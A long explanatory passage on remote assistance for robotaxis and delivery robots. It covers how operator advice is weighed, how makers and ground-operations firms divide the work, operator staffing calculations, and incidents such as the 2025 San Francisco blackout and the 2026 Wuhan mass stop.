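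A Waymo car acting on a wrong answer can still avoid collisions, but this protection is incomplete. Waymo wrote in the 2025 recall report that the sensors designed to detect people remained fully functional while its cars passed school buses. But drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child may come out from behind it, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see. In one earlier Austin incident, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal.

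In the Santa Monica collision, which did not involve an operator's advice, hard braking made the impact much less severe but did not prevent it. Waymo says that its car detected the child immediately and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her, Shepardson reported. A car that relies on braking beside a school bus is less safe than one that stays stopped.

A second sensor protects people only if the software lets it override both the first sensor and the operator. Koopman expects readers to object that lidar would detect a pedestrian whom an operator had mistaken for a shadow. He answers that a Cruise car once hit a city bus that its lidar had detected, apparently because the software gave priority to its cameras.

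Koopman would prefer to have either the computer or a qualified human driver fully in charge at any moment. A computer that cannot handle a situation would have to hand over the driving safely, and where remote driving is not feasible, the vehicle would need a safety driver on board. This would make it clear who is driving, but a remote driver can also misread a scene, as Tesla's crash in Houston shows, and full control would not have given the agent in Michigan a better view of the bus.

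### Making a wrong answer less dangerous

An ADS could treat an operator's answer as one piece of evidence instead of as final. The Austin car had stopped for the bus, so its software had presumably assigned some probability to the signals being on. A calculation with invented numbers shows how it could combine that estimate with the agent's reply.

Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that a bus's signals are on, which is odds of 9 to 1. Agents answer "No" for 99% of buses whose signals are off and, by mistake, for 2% of buses whose signals are on. A "No" therefore multiplies the odds by 2/99, to about 0.18 to 1. There is still a 15% chance that the signals are on, which is far too high for the vehicle to drive past the bus.

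If a second agent also answers "No", the chance falls to about 0.4%. This holds only if the two agents make mistakes independently. The second agent should therefore see a different view or receive a differently worded question, and should not see the first answer.

Some answers need less checking than this. An answer that wrongly keeps a vehicle stopped for a school bus causes a short delay, but one that wrongly lets it drive on may put a child in danger. It would make sense to accept an answer that keeps the vehicle still from one person and require more evidence for one that lets it move. The rule would have to be reversed where standing still is the greater danger, such as on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance.

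A company can also keep its vehicles away from places where a wrong answer could be serious. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Koopman suggested two less disruptive options, putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to route the cars around school buses. As far as he knew, Waymo had done neither.

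## How the vehicle maker and the ground-operations company divide the work

A remote operator can send guidance to a stopped vehicle but cannot change its tyre, clean its sensors or correct its software. Field crews, mechanics and engineers do those jobs, and they may work for a different company. How the companies divide the work affects who learns of a problem first, who has the information to explain it and who is allowed to put the vehicle back on the road.

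### Who does what

The table shows three ways to divide the main tasks. "Maker" means the vehicle maker, "ground company" means the ground-operations company, and "ADS" means the automated driving system. The entries combine documented cases with inferences about tasks that companies have not described.

| Task | Maker does everything | Maker hires contractors for parts | Ground company runs vehicles it did not make |
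|---|---|---|---|
| ADS software and fault analysis | Maker | Maker | Maker |
| Remote monitoring | Maker | Maker | Ground company, maker or both |
| Remote assistance | Maker | Maker and staffing vendors | Maker, or ground company using the maker's tools |
| Rider support | Maker | Maker or a call-centre vendor | Ground company or ride-hailing platform |
| Dispatch | Maker | Maker | Ground company or ride-hailing platform |
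| Recovery | Maker's field crew | Contractor's field crew | Ground company's field crew |
| Towing | Maker | Towing firm that the maker calls | Towing firm that the ground company calls |
| Repair | Maker | Contractor, with the maker's help on sensors and computers | Ground company, with the maker's help on sensors and computers |
| Charging | Maker | Contractor | Ground company |
| Cleaning | Maker | Contractor | Ground company |
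| Dealing with police | Maker | Maker by phone, contractor at the scene | Ground company at the scene, maker for questions about the ADS |

Software and fault analysis stay with the maker in every column because other companies seldom have its source code or engineering tools. Charging and cleaning are the easiest tasks to hand over because the staff have to be near the vehicle but do not need to know how its software works. Remote assistance is harder to assign because an operator can do it from anywhere but needs to understand the ADS's requests and how it will use the answers.

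Two firms may share the maker's role. Waymo (2026) announced in October that Toyota will assemble bZ4X cars and fit them with Waymo's hardware at one plant in Toyota City, Japan. The companies plan to start testing the cars in Japan in 2027 and to use them later in the United Kingdom and other markets. If one of these cars breaks down, a mechanic may have to work out whether the fault is in Toyota's car or Waymo's hardware to know which company's engineers to call.

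### Makers that use their own staff

Tesla comes closest to doing everything itself. It told Markey that its teams design, build, sell and service its products in-house. Its remote operators are all employees and work in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California, with Palo Alto providing backup for the Austin service. If they cannot move a stopped car, a Tesla field representative may have to recover it. Tesla did not say who tows, charges or cleans its cars, so it may use contractors for some of that work.

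Aurora and May Mobility also keep remote assistance in-house. Aurora's specialists work at its sites in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh. May Mobility's agents all work at its headquarters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, although the company has made more than 20 deployments. A transit authority could therefore offer a May Mobility service without employing remote assistance staff.

### Waymo's vendors and local partners

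Waymo hires vendors to provide remote assistance from the Philippines and hires local partners to look after the cars in the cities where they drive.

In February 2026 Waymo had remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half of its agents in each country. Waymo told Markey that it oversees the Philippine agents through its vendors, "with direct Waymo supervision". Supervisors help agents in real time and work with Waymo's programme managers to check the quality of the agents' work. Waymo did not name the vendors or say whether its American agents are its own employees.

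Waymo divides remote work by difficulty as well as by location. An agent in the Philippines may suggest a path around an obstacle, but the specially trained Event Response Team in the United States handles collisions.

An agent may therefore have to hand over a case partway through. For example, an agent might open a routine question about an object in the road and see that the car has hit someone. Waymo keeps its escalation procedures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly such a case reaches the American team or how much information the first agent passes on. Waymo's software enforces part of the division by limiting each agent to the tools for which that agent holds a certificate. Agents cannot change their certification records, so a vendor that is short of staff cannot simply give a difficult request to someone unqualified.

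In the cities, Waymo's partners provide mechanics, electricians for the chargers, staff who prepare cars for riders, security guards and depot managers. *Element partners with Waymo to scale autonomous mobility* (Zulovich, 2026) describes a multi-year agreement with Element Fleet Management that began in San Diego and will extend to other markets. Element will provide "end-to-end fleet management and operational services". The two companies listed fleet readiness, charging, energy use, maintenance, compliance and real-time operational performance among the work that large fleets need.

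The last item could overlap with Waymo's own monitoring. If both companies see that a car has been stopped for ten minutes, they need to have agreed in advance which of them will act.

Local partners matter more as Waymo's service spreads, because each city needs its own depots, chargers and field crews, while one remote assistance centre can serve all the cities. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

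### Fleets that another company runs

Some makers supply the technology and leave more of the service to a company that already runs vehicles. In Shanghai, Pony.ai works with Jinjiang Taxi on a paid robotaxi service. *2025 World AI Conference* (Wang, 2025, in Chinese) reports that Huang Jun, a vice-president of Pony.ai, told Xinhua that the partnership combines the two companies' technology and operating experience. The city gave operating permits to Pony.ai and other technology companies, which must provide trained safety officers, so Pony.ai remains responsible for at least part of the daily operation. In Denmark, WeRide is working with the shared-mobility operator GreenMobility (Walford, August 2026).

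The work may also involve a third company, a ride-hailing platform. Uber (2025) explains in its safety guidelines for driverless services on its platform that some deployments involve both a technology developer and a separate fleet operator. A rider in a stopped car might contact Uber first, although Uber probably cannot see why the car stopped.

Uber asks its partners for a safety plan before they join the platform. The plan must set out how the partner will respond to incidents and communicate with Uber's safety and operations teams. It must also cover monthly reports on collisions, safety incidents, traffic citations and complaints. Uber judges whether a plan is credible but does not verify the evidence behind it, and it acknowledges that it lacks its partners' operational detail. Monthly figures can reveal that one city has too many stops, but they come too late to help with a car that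 is blocking a junction, so the incident plan must specify who calls whom.

In public transport, local authorities are also involved. Wolf and colleagues developed their control-centre framework in a German project whose partners included the shuttle company EasyMile, the telecommunications company T-Systems, the city of Monheim am Rhein and the district of Kelheim. The framework assigns tasks to a remote operator, a fleet manager and a field operator, and the three could work for different organisations.

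### Roles in the Chinese standards

Chinese standards give a more detailed public account of who should do what, although they mostly assign work to roles without specifying which company employs the people in them. The notes to the China Academy of Transportation Sciences' 2025 draft describe four main parts of a robotaxi operation.

- The remote safety officer watches vehicles from a console. When something goes wrong, the officer reports it and, depending on how serious it is, takes over the driving, pulls the vehicle over or works with staff on the ground.
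- The grid safety officer helps the remote officer to deal with abnormal events and accidents. "Grid" probably refers to the area of the city that the officer covers.
- Customer service staff reassure passengers.
- The operations platform receives the remote officer's reports and sends instructions.

After an accident, the remote officer stops the vehicle safely and reports to the platform. The next steps depend on whether the accident damaged property, injured someone or killed someone. In serious cases, the remote officer works with the grid officer and the traffic police.

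The platform also controls shift changes. A remote officer who wants to leave, even because of illness, must report to the platform and wait for confirmation. An officer who takes over a vehicle must check its condition again instead of relying on the previous officer's check. The notes do not specify whether the technology company or the taxi company runs the platform and therefore hears about every problem first.

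A later standard assigns fault diagnosis mainly to people who can reach the vehicle. *Competency Requirements* (China Road Traffic Safety Association, 2025, in Chinese) distinguishes safety officers inside the vehicle, on-site officers who travel to it within a set area, and remote officers. Officers inside the vehicle and on-site officers must be able to diagnose and fix common ADS faults, for example in the sensors or communications. This skill is optional for remote officers, who must instead be able to monitor the vehicle's speed, path and data link, recognise hazards and call for help.

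This makes sense for a loose cable or a dirty lens, which someone at the vehicle can see and fix. But the remote officer gets the alert first and has to decide whether to send anyone. An officer who cannot recognise a fault may keep telling the vehicle to continue, or send a crew to a vehicle that is only waiting for a crowd to pass.

Delivery robots, street sweepers and other slow vehicles have their own standard, *Access and Operation Standards for Low-Speed Autonomous Driving Products* (Low-Speed Unmanned Driving Industry Alliance, 2024, in Chinese). It gives the operating company much more of the work. The company must have separate departments for management, for solving technical problems, and for daily maintenance, monitoring and remote control. Its staff check vehicles before departure, describe and report any that cannot run normally, record the causes of problems and upload the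 vehicles' data every day. The company must also be able to record, analyse and replay events, which requires access to the vehicles' data.

### One stop across the company boundary

Suppose a robotaxi carrying a passenger stops in a traffic lane because one of its lidars has failed. The vehicle maker provides remote assistance, and a ground-operations company manages the fleet, the depot and the field crew. The table follows the order of events in Wolf and colleagues' framework. The diagnosis, the repair and the division of work between the two companies are inferences.

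| Stage | Maker | Ground company |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Remote operator receives the car's request and video | Fleet manager receives the lidar's fault code |
| Diagnosis | Remote operator confirms that the car cannot continue | Fleet manager checks the car's repair history |
| Shutdown | Remote operator deactivates the ADS and informs the fleet manager | Fleet manager sends the field crew |
| Recovery | Remote operator stays available for questions | Field crew helps the passenger and removes the car from the road |
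| Repair | Engineers study the logs | Mechanics replace the lidar |
| Restart | Remote operator tests the connection, activates the ADS and lets the car leave | Field crew checks the car and switches on its sensors |

In this example both companies receive an alert, but neither gets all the information. If the alerts share a case number and appear on both companies' screens, the remote operator does not have to guess why the car stopped, and the fleet manager can see that someone is already dealing with it.

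Any of these people should be able to declare a suspected fault and keep the car where it is. Under the low-speed vehicle standard, for example, operators must stop using a vehicle if they find damage or anything abnormal before departure. Clearing a fault needs more authority, because returning a defective car to the road is more dangerous than holding back a sound one. The ground company can reasonably clear a car after replacing a flat tyre, but only the maker has the information to rule out a fault in the automated driving system.

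The two companies have to work together to restart the car. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, a field operator first checks that the vehicle is roadworthy and switches on its sensors. A remote operator then connects, activates the ADS and gives permission to drive. This is a useful safeguard because the field crew can see whether anyone is under the car, and the remote operator can see whether the new lidar is sending data. Tesla's operators can reboot a car remotely, which is quicker but doesn't include having someone look at the car first.

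The field crew needs to know where the car is, which lane it is blocking, whether anyone is inside, what the suspected fault is and what the remote operator has already tried. Above all, the crew needs to know whether the ADS is active. In the framework, a stopped vehicle with an active ADS is already calculating a path and needs only permission to set off, so the safety of anyone standing in front of it depends on nobody giving that permission by mistake. The ADS stops calculating a path once it is deactivated.

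The crew gets these details second-hand if the remote operator passes them on through the fleet manager. Wolf and colleagues also want remote operators and fleet managers to be able to speak to field operators directly. Direct contact is especially useful when two companies are involved, because the remote operator has seen the street and the fleet manager may not have.

Most cases don't need to go to the maker's engineers. A flat tyre, for example, needs to be reported to them only if tyres keep failing. The engineers should hear about any collision, any unexpected movement, any fault that returns after a repair and any stop that nobody can explain. They should probably hear about the lidar fault too, because the ground company in one city cannot know whether the same part is failing elsewhere.

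Makers with their own remote staff already have procedures for reviewing serious incidents. After an incident, May Mobility analyses what happened and assesses the risk, then decides whether to continue operating or take further measures. Aurora's safety organisation analyses any crash that happens during a remote assistance session. If a contractor had handled the session or the recovery, the review would have to include the contractor's records.

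The ground company and the maker may each need to close their part of the case. The ground company can close the recovery once the passenger is safe and the car is off the road. The maker should close the fault only when it has explained the failure or decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. The car can return to service before then if the new lidar works and the maker agrees, but closing the whole case at that point would hide the open question of why the old lidar failed.

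### Where the handover fails

The companies rarely publish their contracts or handover procedures, so most of the failures below are inferred from how they divide the work. The remedies combine published rules with suggestions.

A contractor may be unable to see the maker's logs. Suppose a mechanic cleans a faulty lidar and it passes the self-test, but the logs show that it fails only after an hour of driving in hot weather. Without access to the logs, the mechanic sends the car out and it stops again the same afternoon.

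Vehicle makers have good reasons to limit access to their logs, which may contain trade secrets and video of passengers. Instead of full access to the logs, a contract can list what the ground-operations company will see for each vehicle in its care, such as fault codes, the software version, recent stops and a plain description of the suspected cause. The contract can also set a time limit for providing this information and name an engineer to call if the information is not enough.

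The contract should also cover preserving evidence. Under the low-speed vehicle standard, a vehicle's recorder must save data when the vehicle makes an emergency stop, has a collision or tries to reach a minimal risk condition. Manufacturers, service providers and local authorities can ask for it to save data on other events. The recorder should have a read-only port, which would let a contractor copy the data but not alter it.

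A field crew's findings can also fail to reach the maker. When Cruise first classified its 2023 collision internally, it relied on the remote assistance team, not on the contractor who had found evidence at the scene that the car had moved. A procedure can require the maker to ask the field crew for observations and photographs before it classifies any collision.

Each side may also assume that the other is acting. For example, the remote operator may think a crew is on its way while the crew waits for the operator to confirm that the ADS is off. The same can happen with emergency calls. Wolf and colleagues make the fleet manager responsible for contacting the emergency services, but a remote operator who is connected during an accident should also call them if necessary. If the two work for separate companies, they can't check with each other as quickly as colleagues in one room, so each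 may believe that the other has already called.

One named person should be in charge of the case at any moment, and should stay in charge until someone else accepts it, just as a Chinese remote officer may not leave before the platform confirms. If nobody accepts within a set time, perhaps one minute for a car in a traffic lane, the software can alert a supervisor at each company. Whoever first sees that someone may be hurt, though, should call emergency services, because a duplicate call does much less harm than no call.

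Paying people for speed can discourage them from escalating. Waymo measures its agents partly by handling time, but none of the seven companies told Markey how it pays its vendors. Suppose a vendor earns a fixed fee for each request it closes, and that a routine request takes 30 seconds while an escalation takes five minutes. An agent could close ten routine requests in the time it takes to escalate one, so the vendor loses income on each escalation whenever other requests are waiting. A field crew that earns a fee for each car it returns to service has a similar reason to call a car repaired before anyone has found the cause.

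Paying for staffed hours removes most of this pressure, though it gives the vendor less reason to work quickly. A contract could keep a target for response time but stop counting time once an agent escalates. The maker should check a sample of the cases that agents did not escalate, and choose the sample itself, because a vendor has little interest in finding its own mistakes. Contractors' staff also need a safe way to report problems. Aurora bans retaliation against employees who report safety concerns, and a maker could let everyone who works on its vehicles use the same reporting channel as its employees.

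The maker may change the software without telling remote operators or field crews. An update can alter what a fault code means, which situations prompt a request or how a car behaves around a field crew. It can also have effects that even the maker's engineers do not expect, as when some Waymo cars drove past school buses after a 2025 update. Operators and crews who know about a recent update are more likely to connect it with odd behaviour and report it.

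Under the low-speed vehicle standard, the maker must assess an update's effect on safety, test it and make sure that the vehicle will be in a safe state during installation. The maker must also tell users the update's purpose, content, duration, precautions and result, and the vehicle's operator must confirm receipt. A robotaxi contract could use the same rule and add a few days' notice for changes that affect the vehicle's behaviour or fault codes, with an exception for urgent safety fixes. Zoox already gives its remote staff extra training when their tools change or the service area grows.

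The maker and the ground company have to notify each other of changes that affect the vehicle. A ground company that replaces a bumper or fits a different tyre may slightly change where a sensor points or how the car brakes. The contract should therefore list which parts and repairs need the maker's approval, and which require recalibrating the sensors before the car drives again.

### Why companies split the work or keep it together

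The strongest reason to hire a ground-operations company is that somebody has to be near the vehicles. A remote operator can alert the railway about a car on a crossing, but if the car will not move, only people at the crossing can get it off the tracks. A taxi or fleet-management company may already have depots, mechanics and knowledge of the city. A maker that enters several cities a year would otherwise have to develop all of this itself.

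Round-the-clock cover is a weaker reason to use overseas vendors, since Aurora covers day and night with employees in the United States. Waymo told Markey that a mix of local and international staff supports its operations at all hours. The time difference helps with night shifts, because midnight in California is mid-afternoon in the Philippines. Lower wages are probably part of the appeal of overseas vendors, although Waymo did not mention cost.

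Keeping the work in one company makes it easier to learn from each stop. Motional can train its software on paths that its agents have reviewed, and May Mobility builds training simulations from sessions that agents could have handled better. Both companies could do this with contractors, but only if the contract gave them the recordings. A maker with its own staff also avoids depending on a contractor that might lose workers, raise its prices or leave the city.

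Working for the same company does not guarantee that staff communicate well. After the 2023 collision, Cruise took hours to interpret data that its own remote assistance centre already held. No public figures compare the error rates of employees and contractors, so the main argument for in-house remote assistance is access to information. A maker can remove much of that advantage by giving a vendor's agents the same fault data, update notices and direct line to engineers as its own staff. If it will not share these, it has good reason to keep remote assistance in-house and contract out only the work that must be done beside the vehicle.

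## How many operators a fleet needs

The number of remote operators a company needs on duty depends on how often vehicles send requests, how long each request takes, how long a vehicle can acceptably wait, and how many requests arrive together. Companies can plan for an ordinary day with the methods call centres use. Planning for requests that arrive together is much harder, as Waymo found during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

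### From requests to operators

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 vehicles are on the road and each sends a request every two hours on average. Together they send 500 requests an hour, or 8.33 a minute. If each request takes an operator one minute, the work keeps 8.33 operators busy on average. Nine operators could keep up, but vehicles would often queue because requests arrive unevenly and an operator can't use a quiet minute to answer a request that hasn't arrived yet.

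Call centres estimate these queues with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary, with many short and a few long. If *a* is the workload (here 8.33) and *c* is the number of operators, the share of requests that have to wait is X / (S + X), where X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a) and S is the sum of a^k / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1.

The average wait over all requests is the share of requests that wait, multiplied by the time per request and divided by c − a. With 12 operators, about 18% of requests wait, so the average is 0.176 × 60 / 3.67, or about 3 seconds.

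| Operators | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait | Time to clear 1,000 requests sent at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 76% | 68 seconds | 111 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 18 seconds | 100 minutes |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 3 seconds | 83 minutes |
| 15 | 56% | 3% | 0.2 seconds | 67 minutes |

With 12 operators, about 14 requests an hour still wait more than 30 seconds, which is longer than the average. A wait that long may be acceptable for a car at the kerb but not for one in the middle of a junction.

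On a normal day, a few extra operators nearly eliminate the wait, but they make little difference if all 1,000 vehicles send a request at once. The company would need 200 operators to clear those requests in five minutes, and on a normal day those operators would be idle 96% of the time.

Requests can overwhelm a control room even if they don't all arrive at once. Suppose each vehicle starts sending a request every hour instead of every two. The fleet then sends 16.7 requests a minute, but 12 operators can answer only 12. The queue grows until about 280 vehicles have stopped and the 720 still driving send only 12 requests a minute, as many as the operators can answer. By then a vehicle spends about 23 minutes stopped for each request.

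Large fleets also need fewer operators per vehicle. In a fleet of 100 vehicles with the same pattern of requests, two operators would leave 25% of requests waiting and three would leave 6%. The larger fleet had 1.2 operators per 100 vehicles. A company's ratio of operators to vehicles can therefore fall as it grows, even if its vehicles need help just as often.

### Published ratios

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet figure includes cars that were charging or parked, so there were fewer than 43 moving cars per agent. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team.

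Some press reports said Waymo employs 70 operators. Keeping one position staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 70 positions need nearly 300 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

Waymo does not appear to have published a later count. At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles in operation, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). By November Waymo had at least 4,488 vehicles, which would require about 105 agents at the February ratio.

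Waymo's service has also become busier. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. In February, Waymo gave just over 400,000 a week across all its cities. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Empty cars can also send requests, so the number of rides is a poor guide to the operators' workload.

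In China, Ministry of Transport guidance from December 2023 lets a remote safety officer cover at most three vehicles. The robotaxi company Pony.ai had 2,768 vehicles on 30 September 2026, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). If all of them were on the road under that limit, the company would need 923 officers on duty at once, compared with 65 at Waymo's ratio. These figures are only illustrative, since some of Pony.ai's cars are outside China and not all of them drive at the same time.

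Chinese officers watch particular vehicles and must be ready to take over, so the number needed depends on how many vehicles one person can follow. Waymo's agents only answer requests, so the number needed depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. A company could move from three vehicles per person to 40 by no longer having people watch them. The 14-fold difference in vehicles per person therefore doesn't show that Waymo's agents do more work or take less care than Chinese officers.

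### Watching several vehicles at once

Research on attention gives some support to a low limit on how many vehicles one operator monitors. In NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers*, Jing Feng, a psychologist who studies attention and driving, says research shows that operators can monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. China's limit of three falls between those numbers.

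Feng warns against giving one operator two vehicles that are close together, because a third vehicle driving erratically could endanger both at once. A control room could reduce this risk by assigning each operator vehicles in different districts, but the operator would then have to follow traffic in two places.

A low limit on vehicles per operator also leaves operators with little to do, and bored operators miss things. Adding vehicles keeps them busier but makes overload more likely, so no single ratio solves both problems.

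Feng and three co-authors propose a "proactive" approach, in which operators receive more information about each system and watch it more closely so that they can anticipate trouble before the vehicle sends a request. They expect faster and better decisions, but they have not yet tested this with operators overseeing several vehicles or established how long a shift can last before attention fades.

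The proposal goes against the industry's move towards event-driven assistance and would probably need more staff. It would mainly help with vehicles that fail to detect their own problems.

### The 99.2% figure for delivery robots

A delivery service in Seoul has switched from watching its robots continuously to answering requests. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, December 2026) presents the service's results as part of "new data" on how often people step in.

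The number comes from Woowa Brothers, which runs the delivery platform Baemin, and not from a study. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, took it from the company's announcement on 2 December. Lim (2026), in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, also attributes it to the company.

The 99.2% figure is a share of distance, although Lee's headline refers to "journeys". On a 2 km trip, the other 0.8% is 16 metres, roughly the width of a large road crossing, so a robot could need a person on every delivery and still cover 99.2% of its route alone. The figure also leaves out time spent standing still, because a robot covers no distance while it waits for help. Rojas' headline overstates the role of staff by saying they steer the robot "through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel", which the announcement does not support.

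The announcement's more useful figures for staffing are remote interventions per delivery, which fell to about an eighth of their initial level, and the number of robots one operator can oversee, which rose from two or three to more than 20. Both changed by a similar factor, so an operator may be giving about as much help as before, spread over more robots. Woowa Brothers credits the new system, which gives operators a task only when a robot needs help.

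The service has just over 20 robots around one shop in Gangnam, so one person can apparently cover all of them. If heavy rain or a blocked pavement stopped several robots at once, that person would have to help them one at a time.

Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, announced in December that new software had cut interventions by a third, Rojas reports. Because this is also a relative figure, nobody outside the company can work out how many operators the robots need without knowing how often people intervened before.

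### What the robotaxi companies withhold

None of the seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned would disclose how often operators help their vehicles. His office criticises the refusals but does not report the companies' reasons.

In California, companies must report to the Public Utilities Commission any stop of at least 120 seconds that a vehicle cannot end without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined at a conference on 9 January 2026 to say how many vehicles stalled in the San Francisco power cut.

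Waymo (2026) released the number of stops three weeks later in a filing to the commission, but kept its claim of confidentiality for its regular reports. It also repeated an objection to the measure, arguing that without an expert's review of each stop, it is not always clear whether the car needed the help to move on.

The second reason is better than the first. A car may send a request and then resolve the problem alone, so a simple count of requests would exaggerate how much it depends on people. But a company could publish separate counts of requests sent, requests the car resolved before a reply, and replies that changed what the car did. A competitor would seem to gain little from the number of requests per thousand miles, beyond learning how well the software is doing, which the public also has an interest in knowing.

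Public figures give only a loose upper limit on how often operators help. In February, Waymo's cars drove just over four million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles driven. If every agent answered one request a minute without a break, there would be one request about every six miles. The real rate must be lower unless requests take less than a minute, but it could be one request every ten miles or one every thousand.

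When a company adds vehicles faster than operators, a regulator who doesn't know the rate cannot tell whether the company has improved its software or is letting vehicles wait longer. A city also cannot estimate what would happen if the rate suddenly rose tenfold. Markey's office is more concerned with how autonomous the cars are, and considers Tesla's silence the most troubling because Tesla's operators may drive a car directly.

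### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent first, and the car waits for the answer.

The table combines Waymo's filing with the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

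| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable difficulty with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise far above their usual level, and replies slow down |
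| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars stopped more than once, but some accounts of the event, including SFCTA's, reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says the total includes ordinary traffic delays and cars waiting behind other vehicles. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, its spokesperson said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

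SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The incidents made one public transport vehicle 41 minutes late. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such cases and believes its busy staff failed to record others.

Callers to Waymo's emergency hotline also had to queue. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One person's call lasted 53 minutes, and the mayor eventually contacted the company directly. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers had needed five calls and a text from the mayor to get a response.

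### Why the requests overwhelmed Waymo

Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) says that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests during a blackout created a backlog, which delayed replies. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, which could have delayed replies further. Waymo's filing does not mention network trouble, and the backlog alone could explain the long waits.

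The published numbers do not fully account for the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute if spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m. Even if each crossing had taken a minute of an agent's time, 11 agents could have kept pace on average. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty two months later.

Most of the requests may have arrived in a short burst, or each may have taken much longer than a minute in gridlocked streets where police were directing traffic. It may also be that few of the agents on duty held the certificate for this type of request. The remedy depends on the cause, since more agents would not help much if the existing ones lacked the right certificate.

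Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports this, since traffic signals had been dark for five hours when the requests surged, and Waymo kept its service open for almost an hour after that.

At the March hearing, Waymo said it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But Waymo could have refused new trips while finishing the ones in progress.

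City supervisors also objected to Waymo's reliance on agents in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, answered that the agents' location had made no difference to the outage. He is almost certainly right, because the distance adds about a tenth of a second to a reply and these cars waited for minutes.

Handling each car's request separately may not clear a traffic jam. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, pointed out at Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent gives the car at the back permission to go, it still can't move until someone has moved the one in front. A supervisor with a map of the whole jam could tell agents which cars to help first.

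### Preparing for the next surge

Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as a blackout zone, which gives its cars more context so they request fewer confirmations. The company told the hearing that it had improved its ability to bring in staff for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added, KQED reported. SFCTA also lists more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency.

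Reducing requests should help more than adding staff. In the earlier example, 12 operators need 83 minutes to answer 1,000 simultaneous requests. If a blackout marker let 90% of the vehicles proceed without sending a request, the same operators could answer the other 100 in about eight minutes. The company would need 120 operators to answer all 1,000 requests that quickly.

The marker works because one decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones, but a mistake in it would affect every car in the area. If Waymo drew the zone too large, cars might treat a working signal with a dirty or damaged lamp as a dark one. Someone should check the zone's borders against the power company's map and update them as electricity returns.

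San Francisco wants state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, have companies test the plans with local agencies, and give cities the number, duration and location of stops. The city argues that this information would show, for example, whether a robotaxi depot is too close to a fire station. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

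### The mass stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and went to the scene with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The service has more than 1,000 vehicles in the city.

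At least 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped during an outage in Wuhan, according to media reports cited in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

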